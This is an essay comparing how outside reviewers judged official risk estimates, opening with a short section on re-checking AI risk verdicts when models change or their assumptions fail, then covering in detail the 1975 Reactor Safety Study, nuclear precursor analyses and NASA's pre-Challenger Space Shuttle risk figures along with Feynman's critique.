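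A full review of every small update would cost too much, so the reviewer can instead run the same 500 secret questions on the old and new versions and look only at those that just one version gets right. Suppose the new version fails 20 questions that the old one got right, and corrects 8 that the old one got wrong. The error rate has risen by 12 in 500, or 2.4 percentage points. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time, so the reviewer should withdraw the old verdict and test further. If the difference is small, the reviewer can extend the verdict to the new version, provided the test was large enough to detect a change that matters.

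A verdict on a low-risk argument needs a different rule, because the argument can fail while the model stays the same. Under the EU code, developers must repeat their full risk assessment if their reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, or if use of the model changes substantially. A reviewer can set a more precise rule by listing the assumptions behind the verdict and stating that the verdict lapses if any of them proves false. Under such a rule, a favourable verdict on Anthropic's February 2026 claim about known biological weapons would have lapsed when the company discovered that its filters had not been running on its feedback platforms.

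## What reviewers found in official estimates of nuclear reactor risk

Reviews of AI risk reports are too recent to compare with what happened later, but some reviews of nuclear risk are half a century old. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published an estimate of how often reactor cores would melt. Critics attacked it, and an official review group found serious faults in it. The world's reactors have since run long enough to give a rough idea of how accurate the estimate was.

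### Calculating the risk of an accident nobody has seen

A probabilistic risk assessment calculates the chance of an accident from the failure probabilities of a system's parts. Engineers can use it to estimate the risk of a meltdown before one has happened, because pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates. They draw two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches wherever a safety system might work or fail. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as a pump that won't turn on, and traces its possible causes.

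Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. The plant has two emergency pumps. Either can cool the core alone, and each fails 1 time in 100. If both fail, the core melts, and the containment building around it then has a 1 in 10 chance of failing too. The event tree has three outcomes:

| After the pipe breaks | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year |
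|---|---|---|
| At least one pump works | 1/1,000 × 9,999/10,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Both pumps fail, the building holds | 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 × 9/10 | About 1 in 11 million |
| Both pumps fail, the building fails | 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10 | 1 in 100 million |

The core therefore melts once in 10 million reactor-years. But the 1/10,000 comes from multiplying 1/100 by 1/100, which is right only if the pumps fail independently. Suppose that one in ten pump failures has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a flood or a loss of power. The chance that both fail is then

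$$0.001 + 0.009 \times 0.009 \approx 0.0011$$

which is 11 times as high. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Adding a third pump would cut the calculated risk by a factor of 100 if the pumps were independent. If the shared cause disabled all three, the third pump would reduce the risk by only about 7%.

The NRC's *Proposed Minutes for the ACRS Subcommittee Meeting on Reliability and Probabilistic Assessment* (1983) include one such failure. In February 1973, after an ice storm at the Maine Yankee plant, ice stopped one emergency pump's supply valve from opening and another's from opening fully.

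### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1957, a study for the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, found that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people. The commission polled experts and put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor-year. It admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

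Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later led a three-year project to calculate the risk, using methods developed by the Defense Department and NASA. The NRC published the results in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400. Rasmussen's team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. With the 100 reactors that the NRC expected by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a meltdown each year.

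Operating experience could not establish such a low rate. American reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. By the 3/n rule, that record rules out only rates above 1 in 67 per reactor-year, which is 300 times the study's estimate. Any confidence that the rate was lower than 1 in 67 had to come from the study's calculation.

The executive summary compared reactor accidents with everyday dangers. It put an American's chance of dying in a given year at 1 in 4,000 from motor accidents, 1 in 2 million from lightning and 1 in 5 billion from accidents at 100 reactors. It estimated that a reactor accident that killed at least 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteor strike that killed as many.

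These comparisons counted only people who died soon after an accident. A table later in the summary shows that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year would cause about 170 cancers a year for a few decades. Over thirty years, that would be about 5,100 cancers, which the comparison with meteors leaves out. Rasmussen's team said it omitted them because nobody had comparable long-term figures for fires, dam failures and other disasters. But someone comparing the risks of nuclear power and dams would still want to know about the cancers.

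### What the critics and the Lewis group found

The draft drew about 90 letters of comment. A study group of the American Physical Society criticised its estimates of long-term cancers. The Union of Concerned Scientists (1977), a campaign group, challenged the final version in *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors*. After Congressman Morris Udall raised doubts about the executive summary, the NRC appointed a seven-person group, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. The group included some past critics and defenders of the study.

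Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, concluded that event trees and fault trees were sound and that the NRC should use them more. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience already implied.

The group could not tell whether 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had not counted operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, which made the estimate too high. But it had also handled common-cause failures badly and had dismissed fires and earthquakes as minor risks for reasons that did not convince the reviewers. The team had studied only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others. Many of those lacked an automatic pump shutdown that made one type of meltdown ten times less likely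 in the calculation.

The study's treatment of control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they slide into the core, shows how arbitrary some of its figures were. The team wanted the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail to go in. A single rod failed about 1 time in 10,000. If rods failed independently, all three would fail 1 time in a trillion. If 1% of single failures had a cause that affected all three, the figure would be 1 in a million. The team multiplied the two figures and took the square root:

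$$\sqrt{10^{-12} \times 10^{-6}} = 10^{-9}$$

That procedure gave 1 in a billion. The ordinary average of the same two figures is about 1 in 2 million, or 500 times as high. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They thought the lower figure was absurd and saw no reason to believe the truth lay midway between the two figures on this scale.

The reviewers preferred an NRC staff estimate of how often a whole shutdown system would fail, which was based on an actual case. Testers had found one such system out of action in 659 reactor-years. From this, the staff estimated that the system would fail about 6 out of every 100,000 times it was needed, four to five times the study's figure. One case is weak evidence, but anyone could follow the calculation and add later cases to it.

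Rasmussen's team thought its probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of 5. Lewis and colleagues were sure this factor was too small but didn't calculate a better one. Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television programme *Nuclear Reactors* that he believed Rasmussen agreed.

Greater uncertainty can also mean a higher average risk. The study often gave medians, the middle values of its probability distributions, and some readers mistook them for averages. Suppose the median is 1 in 20,000 and there is a 90% chance that the true rate is within a factor of 5 of it. Under the log-normal distribution the study used, the average is then about 1 in 12,400. If the factor is 30, the average is about 1 in 2,400, even though the median hasn't changed. So although the reviewers hadn't called the estimate too low, their complaint was more serious than it might sound.

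Lewis and colleagues also objected to mistakes that made reactors look more dangerous. The team had "smoothed" its results by adding 10% of each accident category's probability to the neighbouring categories. This raised the estimated risk slightly, but the reviewers called it "plain wrong" and pointed out that people would have protested if it had lowered the risk.

The reviewers were harsher about the executive summary, the only part that most officials and members of the public read. They said it described the report poorly because it understated both the possible harm and the uncertainty. They also found that the main report's calculations were so hard to follow that outside experts had struggled to check them, and that the report's team had evaded or ignored some good criticisms.

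The Electric Power Research Institute, which the electricity industry funds, thought the study's numbers were probably too pessimistic. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that they were too optimistic by a factor of less than 4, if at all. The Lewis group thought the evidence supported much less confidence than that.

### Withdrawn support and Three Mile Island

On January 18, 1979, the NRC accepted the group's findings. The commission's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement in which the commission withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said that it did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable. It still supported wider use of the method. It also told its staff to send the Lewis review to everyone known to have received the study, and to include the review with every future copy of the study.

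Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the water supply to its steam generators. A relief valve then stuck open and let coolant escape. Operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

The accident was good evidence, though far from conclusive, that the study's central estimate was too low. American reactors covered by a later analysis ran for 432 reactor-years between 1969 and 1979. At the central estimate of 1 meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years, they had about a 2% chance of at least one meltdown. At the top of the study's own range, 1 in 4,000, the chance was about 10%.

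The study was more useful for ranking dangers. It found that small leaks, unplanned shutdowns and human errors contributed substantially to the risk. Six months before the Three Mile Island accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC was not giving these enough attention. The accident involved all three. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a history of the project, describes the study as "rescued by a major reactor accident". The study also predicted that a typical core melt would kill fewer than one person, and Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths.

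### Estimating risk from near-accidents

The Lewis group had recommended that the NRC analyse incidents at working reactors. The commission set up a programme to do so in the summer of 1979, according to the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). Minarick and Kukielka published the programme's first major results in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982). They searched about 19,400 incident reports from 1969 to 1979, examined 529 in detail and identified 169 precursors, events that could have been steps towards severe core damage.

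For each precursor, they used an event tree to estimate the chance that it would have led to severe damage. They added up the chances for the relevant events and divided by the number of reactor-years. Three Mile Island counted as 1 because the damage had actually happened. A 1975 fire in the electrical cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama counted as 0.39. A 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California counted as 0.25. These three events alone give

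$$\frac{1 + 0.39 + 0.25}{432} \approx 0.0038$$

or 3.8 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. With the other events, the total was 4.5. Minarick and Kukielka gave a range of 1.7 to 4.5, because their method might have counted some risks more than once.

The estimated likelihood of severe core damage was 34 to 90 times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate for a core melt. Duke Power, an electricity company, pointed out that severe core damage was about ten times as likely as a core melt. Allowing for that reduces the ratio to between 3 and 9.

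When the researchers rechecked a tenth of the reports, they found four precursors that the search had missed. They estimated that they had found 83% of the total. The study also gave a low probability to an incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio that resembled Three Mile Island, because the plant's report left out important details.

### The industry's rebuttal

In September 1982, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, replied that the estimate was 30 times too high. It argued that Minarick and Kukielka had left out some backup equipment, included irrelevant failures and underestimated operators' ability to improvise.

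Minogue (1983) compared the two sides' figures in *Interim Research Information Letter 136*. He directed the NRC's research office, which had sponsored the precursor study, so he wasn't neutral either.

| Event | Precursor study | Industry institute |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | 1 | 0.27 |
| Browns Ferry fire | 0.39 | 0.0036 |
| Rancho Seco instrument failure | 0.25 | 0.00036 |

The institute reduced the weight of Three Mile Island by spreading the accident over about 1,500 reactor-years, including experience abroad and after 1979. This was unfair because the institute didn't look for near-accidents in the extra years, and adding years without counting their dangerous events is bound to lower the estimated rate.

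The other differences depended heavily on judgement. Minarick and Kukielka multiplied each failure by 0.1 if operators could easily fix it from the control room, by 0.5 if they could fix it at the equipment, and by 1 if they couldn't fix it in time. The institute often replaced a 1 with 0.5, 0.1 or 0.01. If an accident requires two failures and a reviewer changes both factors from 1 to 0.1, the accident's estimated probability falls by a factor of 100 without any new evidence about the equipment.

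Minogue's staff thought the factor of 30 came from leaving out Three Mile Island and comparing the remaining events. In their like-for-like comparisons, the estimates differed by a factor of about 4 to 7. With all events included, for example, the precursor study's figure was 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years and the institute's was 0.76.

The industry's criticisms did expose errors. Dairyland Power, which ran the La Crosse reactor in Wisconsin, complained that the researchers had misunderstood its cooling systems. The researchers admitted the mistake and cut the estimated chance of damage in one incident from 1.8% to about 0.012%. After considering the reviews, they lowered their overall range only slightly, to between 1.3 and 3.5 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years.

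Neither side clearly won the dispute. The NRC's safety advisers generally supported the precursor programme but expected large disagreements to remain, because both sides relied on subjective judgement. Minogue considered the overall accident rate the programme's least reliable result and the list of serious incidents its most reliable. His office's preliminary estimate for 1980 and 1981 was much lower, at 0.25 per 1,000, which may partly reflect improvements after Three Mile Island.

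Later official estimates went through more review. In 1987, the NRC published a draft of the successor to the Reactor Safety Study. After receiving comments, it substantially changed both the analysis and the report, then published a second version in 1989. According to the NRC, that version had two peer reviews. In the new study, the NRC warned readers to be cautious about any core-damage estimate below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, because the calculations might have missed some events.

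In a later report, the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that risk assessments assumed plants always followed safety rules, although plants reported more than a thousand violations a year. The NRC's advisers defended the method, but acknowledged in *Union of Concerned Scientists Report, "Nuclear Plant Risk Studies"* that the group had to work from summaries without seeing the full assessments.

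### What later accidents can show

By the mid-2020s, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Three accidents had severely damaged reactor cores: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors melted down. The older estimates would have implied these totals if their rates had applied to every reactor throughout:

| Estimate | Accidents expected in 20,000 reactor-years |
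|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study | 1 |
| Reactor Safety Study, top of its range | 5 |
| Precursor study | 34 to 90 |
| Precursor study divided by the industry's 30 | 1 to 3 |
| Actual | 3 accidents, at 5 reactors |

The count is well below what the precursor study would imply, but Minarick and Kukielka were estimating the rate for American reactors in the 1970s and expected it to fall. American reactors have since run for about 4,000 more reactor-years without another such accident, whereas the old rate would imply between 7 and 18. The count doesn't show whether reactors became much safer after Three Mile Island or the estimate was too high from the start.

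It is also hard to say whether the Reactor Safety Study was too optimistic. If one accident is expected, three or more will happen by chance about 8% of the time. Counting damaged reactors instead gives five, and the chance of five or more is about 0.4%, but this calculation treats the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent when the same earthquake and tsunami caused them all.

The number of accidents also depends on how an accident is defined. A broader count would include the partial melting of fuel at the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Rasmussen's team had not studied reactors of these types, or of Chernobyl's type, a Soviet design with graphite in its core and no American-style containment building.

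This weakens an argument by the journalist Daniel Ford, quoted in Pearls and Irritations' *The risks of nuclear power*. In 1982, Ford wrote about figures suggesting that another major accident was about three years away, and later noted that Chernobyl had followed "roughly on schedule". But an accident at a Soviet reactor is weak evidence of whether an estimate for American reactors was accurate, and by Ford's own reckoning Fukushima was late.

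Counting only American reactors makes the comparison fairer but leaves only one accident. At the study's rate of 1 in 20,000, there was about a 20% chance of at least one in the 4,400 or so reactor-years since 1969, so the record is compatible with the estimate, but also with a rate ten times higher. Showing from experience alone that meltdowns are rarer than 1 in 20,000 would take about 60,000 reactor-years without one. The world's 400 or so reactors would need 150 years to accumulate that many, and by then engineers would have replaced nearly all of them with different designs.

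## What reviewers found in official estimates of Space Shuttle risk

Official estimates of Space Shuttle risk are easier to check than those of reactor risk, because reactor accidents are too rare to settle whether those estimates were right. NASA, the US space agency, flew the Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two crews. Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, on the 25th flight, and Columbia broke apart in 2003 while returning to Earth.

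Before the Challenger accident, NASA managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's 1986 report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that at this rate NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

### The estimates before Challenger

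NASA's distrust of risk calculations dated from the Apollo Moon flights. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, explain that Apollo's analysts used deliberately cautious failure rates for each part of the spacecraft, which made success look very unlikely. For example, a spacecraft with 20 essential systems that each fail 1% of the time has an 82% chance of success, but doubling every failure rate cuts that to 67%. NASA largely gave up such calculations instead of using more realistic rates, though its staff later quoted failure rates of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million with little justification.

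Most of the argument about the Shuttle concerned its two boosters, large solid-fuel rockets that helped it off the ground. The Wiggins analysis, a contractor's study from around 1980, started from the failure rate of earlier solid rockets and adjusted it sharply downwards. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives the study's range of failure estimates as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Established solid rocket designs had failed about once in 50 flights, or once in 25 for a vehicle with two of them. Reaching 1 in 10,000 requires assuming that the Shuttle's boosters were at least 400 times less likely to fail than their predecessors.

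In 1983, Weatherwax and Colglazier reviewed the estimates on behalf of the US Air Force. From documented failures in Air Force, Navy and NASA rocket programmes, they concluded that a booster would fail in about 1 in 35 launches. *Mass. Rep. Demands Explanation on Booster*, a 1986 article in *The Harvard Crimson*, reports their view that more optimistic estimates had "no quantitative justification at all". They added that the earlier NASA-commissioned study behind those estimates clearly acknowledged this.

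The 1 in 100,000 figure had even less evidence to support it. NASA required the analysts who did its early risk studies to use its own experts' opinions as data, and those experts estimated the chance of booster failure at 1 in 100,000 without any formal analysis. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed* reports that NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told Congress after the accident that the figure was a "design objective" that the agency reached by engineering judgement. He said that NASA had built the boosters to that level of safety, but the objective itself was not evidence that they met it.

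Managers also gave the same figure, 1 in 100,000, for the boosters, the main engines and the whole Shuttle. These cannot all be right, because if the boosters and the engines each had that chance of destroying a flight, the risk to the whole Shuttle would be at least 1 in 50,000. Other accounts differ too. The public heard that the Shuttle was as safe as a Boeing 747. In the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, a NASA director puts the official estimate at 1 in 10,000, while the *Crimson* article implies about 1 in 350 for the boosters.

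### How Feynman checked the figures

Feynman wanted to know whether managers and engineers disagreed about the main engines as they did about the boosters. At NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, he asked three engineers and a manager to write down the chance that the engines would cause a flight to fail. In a lecture, Feynman (1987) recalled that all three engineers put the chance at about 1 in 200. The manager wrote that he couldn't quantify it. When Feynman pressed him, he said he was 100% confident, "minus epsilon", and then that epsilon was 1 in 100,000.

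Asking for written answers took a few minutes and kept the engineers from adjusting their figures to suit the manager in the room. But only four people answered, and engineers elsewhere gave different estimates. Feynman's appendix reports an estimate of 1 in 300 from engineers at Marshall and 1 in 10,000 from engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines. An independent engineer who advised NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. The familiar contrast between engineers at 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000 omits this wide disagreement among engineers.

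Feynman then looked for the reasoning behind each figure. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had to decide whether the Shuttle should carry explosives so that ground controllers could destroy it if it fell towards a city. He had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid rockets, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought leaving out the early flights of new designs might give 1 in 50, and very careful inspection and choice of parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100. He doubted anyone could reach 1 in 1,000 with the technology of the time.

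Feynman found an argument for management's figure in a 1985 NASA safety analysis. NASA argued that past failure rates came from unmanned rockets, whereas the Shuttle carried people, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He also noticed that NASA rejected the historical failure rate but cited its own history of success in the same argument.

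He made a rough estimate for the engines himself. In about 250,000 seconds of running, they had failed seriously about 16 times, with 13 of the failures in the first half of that period. NASA had probably fixed most of the causes, so he guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new kind of failure. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, which gives

$$\frac{1 \text{ failure}}{250{,}000 \text{ seconds}} \times 500 \text{ seconds} = \frac{1}{500}$$

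per engine per mission, before counting faults that NASA already knew about and hadn't fixed. This was generous. The three failures in the most recent 125,000 seconds, taken at face value, imply about 1 in 83. Neither number is precise, but anyone can see where they come from and argue with the assumptions.

### Treating damage as evidence of safety

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of each booster. On several flights, hot gas had leaked past the rings or eroded them. The designers had not expected this, but the flights had succeeded, so NASA accepted the damage in its reviews and cleared the next flight. Feynman compared this to playing Russian roulette and taking comfort from surviving the first shot.

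When officials considered whether Challenger was safe to launch, they noted that gas on an earlier flight had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so they concluded that they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked.

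NASA also had a mathematical model of the erosion, a curve fitted to scattered measurements, some twice as high as the curve and some half as high. Because of this scatter alone, a ring predicted to lose a third of its radius could easily lose two-thirds. Gas could also get past a barely eroded ring.

According to NASA records cited in Powell's *Risky Business* (1989), 12 of the 25 launches up to and including Challenger had some kind of booster malfunction. At that rate, the risk could be as low as 1 in 100,000 only if fewer than one malfunction in about 48,000 was bad enough to destroy the Shuttle, and nobody had evidence for that. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite a later analysis showing that near-misses before Challenger could have revealed a much higher risk, as the precursor studies did for reactors.

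The engine rules had also become less strict. NASA originally certified a part for a given running time only if two samples had run for twice as long without failing. When some turbine blades cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set their limit at 1,375 seconds, about twice what the old rule would have allowed. US aviation regulators counted a cracked blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a blade that broke completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman accepted that the cracks might grow slowly enough for this to be safe, but he questioned how well anyone knew that.

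By contrast, Feynman thought the system for checking the Shuttle's flight software was excellent. A separate group tested the software as a suspicious customer would and treated any error as serious. It had found only about six. Feynman warned against managers' suggestion to cut this testing to save money. His praise makes his criticism of the boosters and engines more convincing, and the software group is a good example of the effective challenge that bank regulators later asked for.

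Feynman's findings nearly went unpublished. By his own account, the commission's executive officer said he had shown them to all the members, but none of those Feynman asked had seen them. Feynman told the chairman to take his name off the main report unless his own report appeared unaltered as an appendix. He thought he could speak more freely than the other members because he worked for a university, the California Institute of Technology. One of the others still worked at NASA, and another was an Air Force general.

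### What NASA calculated afterwards

After the Challenger accident, NASA reviewed its list of critical parts, which grew from 2,369 to 4,686. Engineers couldn't tell from the list alone what to fix first, so a National Research Council committee advised NASA to rank the items by how likely they were to fail and to use quantitative methods for setting priorities. The committee's final report was *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988). According to Paté-Cornell and Dillon, its main criticism was that NASA had based its earlier figures almost entirely on opinion although useful test data existed.

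Many people at NASA resisted a full probabilistic risk assessment because they thought it would cost too much and the money would do more good spent on the Shuttle itself. The first attempt to cover every phase of a mission came in 1995. It put the risk of losing a Shuttle between 1 in 76 and 1 in 230, with a central figure of 1 in 145, according to *NASA Puts Shuttle Mission's Risk at 1 in 100* (Broad, 2005).

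These estimates were far more realistic but could still mislead. A 1998 study put the risk at 1 in 234. NASA later estimated that the real risk had risen by about 80% around then, because it had stopped using Freon to apply foam insulation to the fuel tank and more debris was hitting the Shuttle. A study in the early 1990s had already found that foam could damage the heat-resistant tiles, and that separate NASA centres managed the tank and the tiles. In 2003, foam punctured the front edge of Columbia's wing. Two years later, NASA put the risk at about 1 in 100.

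NASA eventually used what it had learned to estimate the risk of each earlier flight. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk had barely fallen over the first 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. It fell substantially only after the accidents made those causes obvious. By the end of the programme, the risk was almost ten times lower than at the start.

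Benjamin and colleagues give the retrospective risk for the first flight as 1 in 12. A newspaper report quoted by collectSPACE gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. At those rates, the chance of at most one loss in 25 flights would be about one in four, so NASA may have been somewhat lucky, or the retrospective figures may be somewhat too high.

The flight record is much harder on the old official figure:

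| Risk per flight | Who gave it | Chance of at least one loss in 25 flights | Chance of at least two losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA managers | 0.025% | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | A federal nuclear safety panel, for boosters only | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100 | Engineers, roughly | 22% | 39% |
| 1 in 35 | The 1983 Air Force review, for boosters only | 52% | 90% |
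| 1 in 10 | NASA's retrospective study, for early flights | 93% | Not applicable, because the risk later fell |

Shuttles were lost on two of 135 flights, a rate of about 1 in 68, but with so few accidents the average risk could have been anywhere from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. That range rules out the managers' estimate but is too wide to show which of their critics was closest.

### Skill or the base rate?

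The outside reviewers were right mainly because they started from the base rate, the share of similar rockets that had failed, and stayed close to it, which took little special knowledge. Silveira objected that the historical figures ignored better designs and the extra safety margins on rockets that carry people. His objection was reasonable and might have justified an estimate two or three times lower, but not one a thousand times lower.

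An appendix that the National Academies published with the research council's report starts from 1 failure in 25 flights for a pair of boosters and shows how to adjust that rate for differences between the Shuttle's design and earlier ones. The second O-ring in each joint suggests a lower risk, while the shape of the insulation suggests a higher one. In its argument to Congress, NASA mentioned only differences that lowered the risk.

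Even the reviewers' adjustments may have been too generous, because they left out the early failures of new designs, and the Shuttle was itself a new design. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* notes that new rockets have failed much more often in their early flights than risk assessments predicted, because the assessments usually describe a mature vehicle. With those failures included, Ullian's 1 in 24 per rocket becomes 1 in 12 for two, which matches the retrospective figure for the first flight. The match is partly luck, since the retrospective figure also covers dangers unrelated to the boosters, such as falling foam.

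A careful calculation would also have been much more accurate than management's guess. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that a detailed assessment before the first flight, made without knowledge of either accident, could have put the risk at about 1 in 42. That is still too low by a factor of 3.5, but it is more than 2,000 times management's figure.

Skill mattered more for finding the cause of a failure than for estimating its likelihood. NASA could have used the base rate to expect a booster failure, but not to learn that the seals would stiffen in the cold. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, knew about the seal problem. The night before the accident, they argued against launching, but their managers overruled them.

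The reviewers used evidence that was also available to NASA's leaders. Feynman learned about the scorched O-rings from a briefing at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory before his first commission meeting. But Ullian needed a realistic number to decide about the explosives, while NASA's managers needed Congress to keep paying for the Shuttle. Feynman suggested that the managers may have exaggerated its safety to protect their funding or sincerely believed their figure because they didn't hear from their engineers, but his evidence doesn't show which.

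### Why the 1983 review changed nothing

Weatherwax and Colglazier's estimate was available more than two years before the Challenger accident. It probably had little effect because nobody at NASA had to either accept it or explain why they didn't. A week or two after the accident, Congressman Edward Markey was still asking the agency for the assumptions behind its lower figures. Their Apollo experience also gave NASA's leaders a reason to dismiss any alarming statistic.

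The review was also easy to set aside because of its subject. It was part of a discussion about launching plutonium, which some spacecraft use for power, rather than the meetings where NASA decided whether the next Shuttle was ready to fly. In those meetings, NASA examined particular faults, including the O-rings, without an overall failure rate to indicate how worried to be. The Air Force review gave such a rate but, as far as the press accounts show, identified no particular fault for engineers to fix.

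If the risk of booster failure was 1 in 35 per flight, the Shuttle had a 50% chance of completing 24 flights without one. Its 24 successful flights before Challenger were therefore only weak evidence against the review's estimate, though each must have made that estimate look worse. They also could not show that the risk was as low as 1 in 100,000.

### The nuclear launch safety panel

Shuttle flights did need an independent review when a spacecraft carried radioactive material. The Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Panel, whose members came from NASA, the Energy Department and the Pentagon, estimated the chance of a nuclear accident. The White House used its findings to decide whether to allow the launch.

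The panel had studied the boosters repeatedly since at least 1983, ahead of two planned missions carrying plutonium. Its analysts used the record of 1,903 solid-rocket launches, and the panel estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance of booster failure. Colonel John Joyce, one of its chairmen, told Congress that the panel "couldn't stretch the historical data" to reach NASA's estimate of 1 in 100,000. The panel had still stretched the data a fair amount, since its estimate was almost 30 times lower than the 1983 review's.

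The panel was still arguing with NASA and had not written its report when Challenger exploded. It would have helped to set a deadline after which the White House received both sides' risk estimates and the reasons for each. The panel was also not fully independent. NASA had a seat on it, and the panel's chairmen told Congress that the White House had forbidden them to speak without permission. The panel had no say over Challenger's last flight, which carried seven people, because there was no plutonium power supply on board.

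Where the panel's remit applied, requiring a review improved the argument for launching. Before the accident, NASA was preparing to send the plutonium-powered Galileo probe to Jupiter. A draft environmental statement said the risk of spreading plutonium should be small because of the Shuttle's "high reliability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Cargo Seen Risky for Shuttle Flights*. To get approval after the accident, NASA had to pay for an independent risk assessment. The assessment put the chance of a Shuttle failure at about 1 in 78 but still found little danger to the public from the plutonium, so the case for launching no longer depended on the Shuttle being almost perfectly safe.
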